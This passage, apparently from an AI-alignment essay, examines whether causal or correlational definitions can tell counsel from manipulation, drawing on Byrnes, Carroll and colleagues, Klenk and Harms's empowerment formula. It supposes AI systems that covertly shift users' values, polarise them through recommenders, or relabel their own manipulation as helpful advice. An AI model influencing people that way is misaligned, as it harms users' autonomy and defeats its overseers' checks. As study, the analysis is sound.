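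Price could answer that we would never have thought of such conditions if we had only watched the world and never acted in it. That may be true, but it is about where the concept came from. A developer who has to decide whether her app manipulates people can use a log to check whether a coin toss chose the posts and whether anything else depended on the coin, but not to check the concept's origin.

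Some safety properties can still be defined in terms of choices. A user can choose to ask a chatbot to stop, and a developer can choose which policy to install, so definitions of obedience and expected return could refer to those choices instead of to do-operators. But nobody can simply choose what a user prefers. Menzies and Price faced the same difficulty with earthquakes, which no human can produce by moving continental plates. They replied that we call the movement of the plates a cause because it resembles situations we can control, such as a seismologist's model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a small model can look right and still leave out processes that matter at full size, so the model has to resemble the real system in its causes. A simulated user whose tastes a developer can set at will is such a model, and it is useful only if tastes affect behaviour in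 real users the same way they do in the simulation.

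## Do interventional definitions capture what people mean?

Suppose a developer could run any experiment on real users, including ones that set their tastes directly. She would know exactly what her chatbot does to people, but she might still not know whether it manipulates them.

Suppose one chatbot accurately explains to smokers what smoking does to the lungs, while another makes up a story that somebody has poisoned this month's cigarettes. With either chatbot, 40% of the smokers quit, compared with 10% of those who talk to neither. The effect is 30 percentage points in both cases, so a definition based only on the size of the effect can't distinguish them. Yet most people would call the explanation counsel and the poison story manipulation.

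### Counsel and manipulation

Requiring the system to tell the truth would rule out the poison story, but true statements can also mislead. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who doesn't want you to board a plane and tells you about real, recent crashes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die, which means the same thing. Philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who deliberately picks the more persuasive figure is manipulating her patient.

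In May 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that people have no coherent way of drawing this line. In his essay, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he looks for what some researchers call a "True Name", a definition precise enough to build into an AI system and robust enough that a very capable system couldn't satisfy it while defeating its purpose.

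Byrnes thinks the everyday concept of manipulation depends on an intuition about free will. We experience our own decisions as starting with us, with no earlier cause. If Bob lies to a woman about what a button does and she presses it, we trace the press back through her to Bob and stop there, as if his will were the ultimate source. On this view, a person is manipulated when their action traces back to someone else's will instead of their own.

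But even a person's deepest wishes have earlier causes, such as her biology, her upbringing and the people she has talked to. Byrnes expects advanced AI systems to understand these causes increasingly well. A rule against manipulation might then stop constraining the systems, because it relies on a view of the will as uncaused, which they would no longer use.

He adds that we often call an influence "counsel" if we like it and "manipulation" if we don't. An AI system that wanted a certain future and also wanted not to manipulate anyone might likewise gradually shift people's norms towards that future while classing its own behaviour as helpful advice.

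Interventional definitions avoid the mistake of treating free will as uncaused, because a causal model represents a person's will as a variable with causes like any other. Intervening on a chatbot's words or on a user's upbringing would show how each affects her choice. But the model doesn't identify which of these influences leaves the choice her own, and people want a definition of manipulation to make that distinction.

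### Proposed repairs and replies

Byrnes reviews several ways to draw the line without the faulty intuition. One is to build an AI system that gives people information but doesn't care what they end up wanting, much as a path-specific objective removes the incentive to change users' tastes. He thinks this fits ordinary intuitions well. But he also wants AI systems to explain surprising truths to people, and doubts that a system can do this well if it doesn't care whether they end up understanding. One reader suggested that the system could aim for people to understand the evidence fully, without aiming for any particular conclusion.

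Another idea is to define agency by what an observer can predict. When a chess master plays a beginner, we can predict that she will win but not which moves she will make. Byrnes objects that someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips might pursue them by clever and unpredictable means, and would still count as an agent. Penalising large effects on people's goals doesn't work either, since learning a true fact can change a person's plans dramatically. Finally, a system could learn from people which interactions they consider good or bad. Byrnes regards this as giving up on a definition, and worries that the system could slowly change the judgments it learns from.

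Some readers thought Byrnes had given up too early. One pointed out that deception can be described without free will, using only causes, beliefs and preferences: an AI system tells a person falsehoods or partial truths, which predictably give her false beliefs, and she acts on them in a way that serves the system's preferences. Byrnes replied that a single example may avoid free will even if our wider use of the concept depends on it, and that he had meant only that we shouldn't take a precise definition of manipulation for granted, as we might for a sock. The reader's description works for the story about poisoned cigarettes, but less clearly for the surgeon, whose patient believes nothing false.

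A second reader proposed testing whether the outcome depends on the listener. If a system's goal is for everyone to favour pink ponies, it will adapt its arguments until each listener does, whatever she was like beforehand. An adviser's conversations, by contrast, end differently for different people. This test is interventional because it depends on what would happen if somebody else were listening. But a good arithmetic teacher also leads every pupil to conclude that 7 × 8 is 56. The test therefore needs an exception for questions with a correct answer, and people disagree about which questions those are.

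A third suggestion was to ask which changes of mind a person regards as legitimate. Suppose she learns that, after a month of reading about trams, she will think the line has a 70% chance of paying for itself. If she trusts the process, she should adopt that figure now. She wouldn't do so if the change were going to come from drink or from somebody undermining her confidence in her own memory. Similarly, many people refuse heroin although they expect they would enjoy it and want more. The reader who suggested this conceded that what makes a change legitimate is still a big question, and probably as complicated as human values.

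Consent might settle some cases, because people can agree in advance to therapy or coaching that will change them. But another reader noted that some of them later conclude that the therapist manipulated them. People who agree to be changed are predicting that they will be glad of the result, and they can be wrong.

### Four ingredients

Carroll and colleagues divide manipulation into components rather than looking for a single test. They find that definitions of it draw on four: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Each raises a question about causes and another that cannot be answered with a causal model.

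| Ingredient | Question about causes | Further question |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Does changing the person raise the system's reward? | Which changes in a person matter? |
| Intent | Does the system act as it does because of that effect? | How consistent must the pattern be? |
| Covertness | How is the system influencing her? | How much of this must she know? |
| Harm | How would she have fared otherwise? | What counts as faring better, and otherwise than what? |

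Incentives and intent are mostly causal concepts, and the definitions in earlier sections cover them. Carroll and colleagues argue that an incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. An untrained system acting at random could, with tiny probability, behave very manipulatively, and a system with an incentive may never learn to act on it. Leaving intent out of the definition is also a problem, because a system trying random actions during training might once do something covert, harmful and rewarding by accident, and calling that manipulation seems too harsh.

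Covertness is partly causal, because the person fails to notice how something is affecting her. She may know that an app recommends posts but not how it chooses them or how its developer trained it. Carroll and colleagues see no general answer to which of these she has to know for the influence not to be covert. Asking her is unreliable, since people may not understand the system and they tend to agree with whatever a survey question suggests.

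They think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They call an influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if she knows about it but doesn't accept it. Nagging is a difficulty for this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. The parent knows what is going on and remains free to refuse, yet many people would call it manipulation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) accordingly treats covertness as a common feature of manipulation, but not a necessary or sufficient one.

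Harm depends most on values. Some researchers avoid the issue by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not. Carroll and colleagues reply that this definition would make a program that chooses maths exercises to help students learn manipulative, since its purpose is to change what students believe. Manipulation can also benefit its target. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Even people who think he did the right thing may wish he had found another way.

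Such cases lead some philosophers to doubt that an exact definition exists, for reasons unrelated to free will. According to the encyclopedia, Shlomo Cohen thinks manipulation is a cluster concept, with no set of features that is both necessary and sufficient. On his view, an influence counts as manipulation to the extent that it resembles clear examples, for instance by exploiting weaknesses or being hard to see through. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes we can name the feature that worries us and ask whether influence of that kind is wrong. A developer could follow her advice by forbidding a chatbot to change users' decisions through false statements. That rule has a fairly clear interventional definition, whether or not it covers all manipulation.

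### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), the philosopher Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influence aimed at a goal, where the means are not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the target. This definition requires neither covertness nor harm. A video site's "watch next" system is an example, because it picks whatever keeps people watching, regardless of whether a video gives them any reason to watch.

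Klenk replaces intention with function, which suits software. A subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers, even if nobody at the company can say who intended it. He also allows that good arguments can manipulate, as when a politician gives voters sound reasons only because her advisers expect sound reasons to win the election.

Another politician might give the same speech to the same voters because she wants them to see the reasons. The words and their effects would be identical, so the politicians differ in why they chose them. Klenk suggests, as a first idea, comparing the chosen method with the one somebody would choose to reveal reasons. On its own, this would clear both politicians, since both gave sound reasons. A better test would change which method works best. If a misleading advert started to win more votes than the speech, only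 the first politician would switch to it.

This test is interventional and resembles the tests for intent. But it still needs an account of what it means to reveal a reason, which Klenk leaves for further work. He also warns that the definition could cover too many generative AI systems. It might even cover a lullaby app, because the app's function is to send children to sleep and it gives them no reasons to sleep.

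### Compared with what?

To say that a system changed someone, we have to compare her with how she would otherwise have been. Suppose Nadia is on her way to buy bacon. Her concern for farm animals is 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, but it would settle at 6 if she thought about it carefully for years. A chatbot could tell her that the shop is closed, show her an accurate report on pig farms, or invent stories of cruelty.

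| What the chatbot does | What Nadia buys | How much she cares afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Bacon | 2 |
| Says, correctly, that the shop is closed | Nothing | 2 |
| Shows an accurate report | Beans | 6 |
| Invents stories | Beans | 6 |

None of the three baselines singles out the lies. Comparing her decision with what she would have done if the chatbot had stayed silent flags all three messages, including the helpful one about the shop. Comparing what she cares about flags both the report and the invented stories. Comparing her with the result of ideal reflection flags nothing, because both the report and the stories bring her to 6.

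Max Harms, who works on making AI systems correctable, used the comparison of values in a formula he published in 2024. Let π be the AI system's policy, π₀ the policy of doing nothing, and V the person's values. The system's score is

$$\text{empowerment}(\pi)\times \text{sim}\big(P(V\mid\pi),\,P(V\mid\pi_0)\big)$$

where "empowerment" measures how much the system increases people's power to get what they value, and "sim" runs from 1 for identical distributions to 0 for distributions that don't overlap. If Nadia would certainly be at 2 without the system and is certainly at 6 with it, the score is 0, however much it has helped her.

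Harms offered this formula as a stopgap. As Byrnes notes, Harms admits that it discourages a system even from talking about the history of philosophy, because such talk may change what people value. Byrnes thought the problem was worse, since any true fact can change what a person wants. Harms replied that the formula concerns what people want for its own sake, not their plans. The system could therefore tell someone that a shop is closed, but shouldn't change how much they care about pigs by telling them intense stories about pigs' suffering. Byrnes then conceded that he might have overstated the objection. Harms has since warned of a critical flaw in the formula's measure of power.

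The comparison also gives odd results when other people are trying to influence Nadia. Suppose a meat company's adverts would lower her concern to 0, and she asks her AI system to block them. She stays at 2 with the system's help but would be at 0 without it, so the formula penalises the system for protecting her. Harms suggested comparing only the next moment. For example, the system could be imagined to have a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of freezing for a minute, and the comparison would use what she would value if it froze now. She would still be at 2, so blocking the adverts would carry no penalty. But if the system moved her by 0.001 each minute, she would move 4 points in under three days without any single comparison showing more than 0.001, so the designer would have to add up the changes.

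Ideal reflection has different problems. Byrnes asks whether it has a definite result, since a person who reflected forever might go mad, and different people might not reach true beliefs. He also has no idea how to train a system to aim at something so abstract.

Even "doing nothing" can be hard to define. A surgeon who has to tell her patient the odds must choose some way to present them. For a recommender, Carroll and colleagues ask whether its absence would mean random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's recommender or no platform. Users might end up more polarised under some of these alternatives than under others. A researcher who estimates how people's preferences would have shifted naturally also has to decide whether a natural shift towards polarisation is an acceptable standard.

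The choice of baseline can change what a system does. Suppose a recommender with a path-specific objective has to choose tomorrow's post tonight. A mild post would get 4 clicks from a user with broad tastes and 2 from one with narrow tastes, while a polarising post would get 3 and 6. The user's tastes are currently broad. The recommender chooses the mild post if the designer holds those tastes fixed, but the polarising one if the designer assumes that the user's friends would have narrowed them by tomorrow. The recommender has no incentive to change the user's tastes in either case.

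### Choosing the variables

Someone has to divide the world into variables before anyone can intervene on them. In an online discussion of the Causal Incentives Working Group's introduction to causal models, a reader objected that the essay took this step for granted. He argued that people mostly divide the world in similar ways, but an AI system may not.

Everitt answered that the variables form a reference frame. Each variable needs a measurement that all observers would agree on and a well-defined way to set it. Once these are fixed, he said, causation is objective, because anyone who sets the same variables and measures the same results will find the same distribution.

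The reader replied with an example in which a sensor controls a sprinkler that should water the lawn only when there is a violet cube on it. The owner puts out a cube, goes away for a week and comes back to dead grass. Somebody had painted the cube in a fine mixture of red and blue, which looked violet to him but did not trigger the sensor. Everitt said that the owner and the sensor had been measuring different variables. He thought this was usually harmless in practice if people test their sensors and check that they use words in the same way, though it might matter for a superintelligent system. But he pointed out that the problem affects all language and is no worse for causal models than for ordinary speech. The reader largely agreed.

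The reply seems right about measurement. A law against manipulation written in plain English also depends on lawyers and engineers meaning the same thing by "preference". Carroll and colleagues describe how this could go wrong with an AI system that represents the world without any boundary between a person's beliefs, her preferences and the system itself. Its planning might not look like planning to influence anyone's mind, even if it had that result.

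Everitt's other condition, a well-defined way to set each variable, is specific to causal models and harder to meet. Suppose an app records whether users are "engaged" with the tram debate. Half of the engaged users are curious, and 20% of them share false stories about it. The other half are angry, and 60% of them do. If the app made everybody engaged by publishing interviews with planners, which make people curious, 20% might share false stories. If it published insults instead, 60% might. P(share | do(engaged)) therefore has no single value until somebody specifies how the app makes people engaged. The effect of changing "the user's preferences" is likewise undefined until somebody specifies how they are changed.

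### Do correlations avoid these problems?

Ordinary conditional probabilities don't require a way to set any variable. Among the engaged users on record, 40% share false stories, and that figure is definite however they became engaged. This part of the objection therefore doesn't apply to a correlational definition. But the 40% depends on the mix of curious and angry users, which will change if the app starts publishing insults. The definition also still depends on the choice of variables. If the log recorded only how strongly each user felt about the tram, not which side she took, an app that pushed people equally hard in both directions might show no correlation with anything.

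Correlational definitions have baselines too, although these are easier to overlook. Mutual information compares the record with how it would look if the posts were shuffled among the users and the opinions stayed the same. The correlational definition of reward hacking compares a policy with a base policy that the designer has to choose.

A correlation between messages and beliefs distinguishes counsel from manipulation no better than a causal effect does. Suppose half of a doctor's patients have a disease. An honest doctor tells each patient the truth, a dishonest one tells each patient the opposite, and every patient believes what she hears. The mutual information between what the doctor says and what the patient believes is 1 bit in both cases.

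Adding the true diagnosis to the record distinguishes the honest doctor from the dishonest one, because all of the honest doctor's patients believe the true diagnosis and none of the dishonest doctor's patients do. So accuracy, one of the norms that a causal effect leaves out, can be defined by correlation. But the correlation doesn't show who made the patients' beliefs accurate, since they may already have read their results in a letter. It also doesn't help with the surgeon, whose patients know the exact odds however she phrases them.
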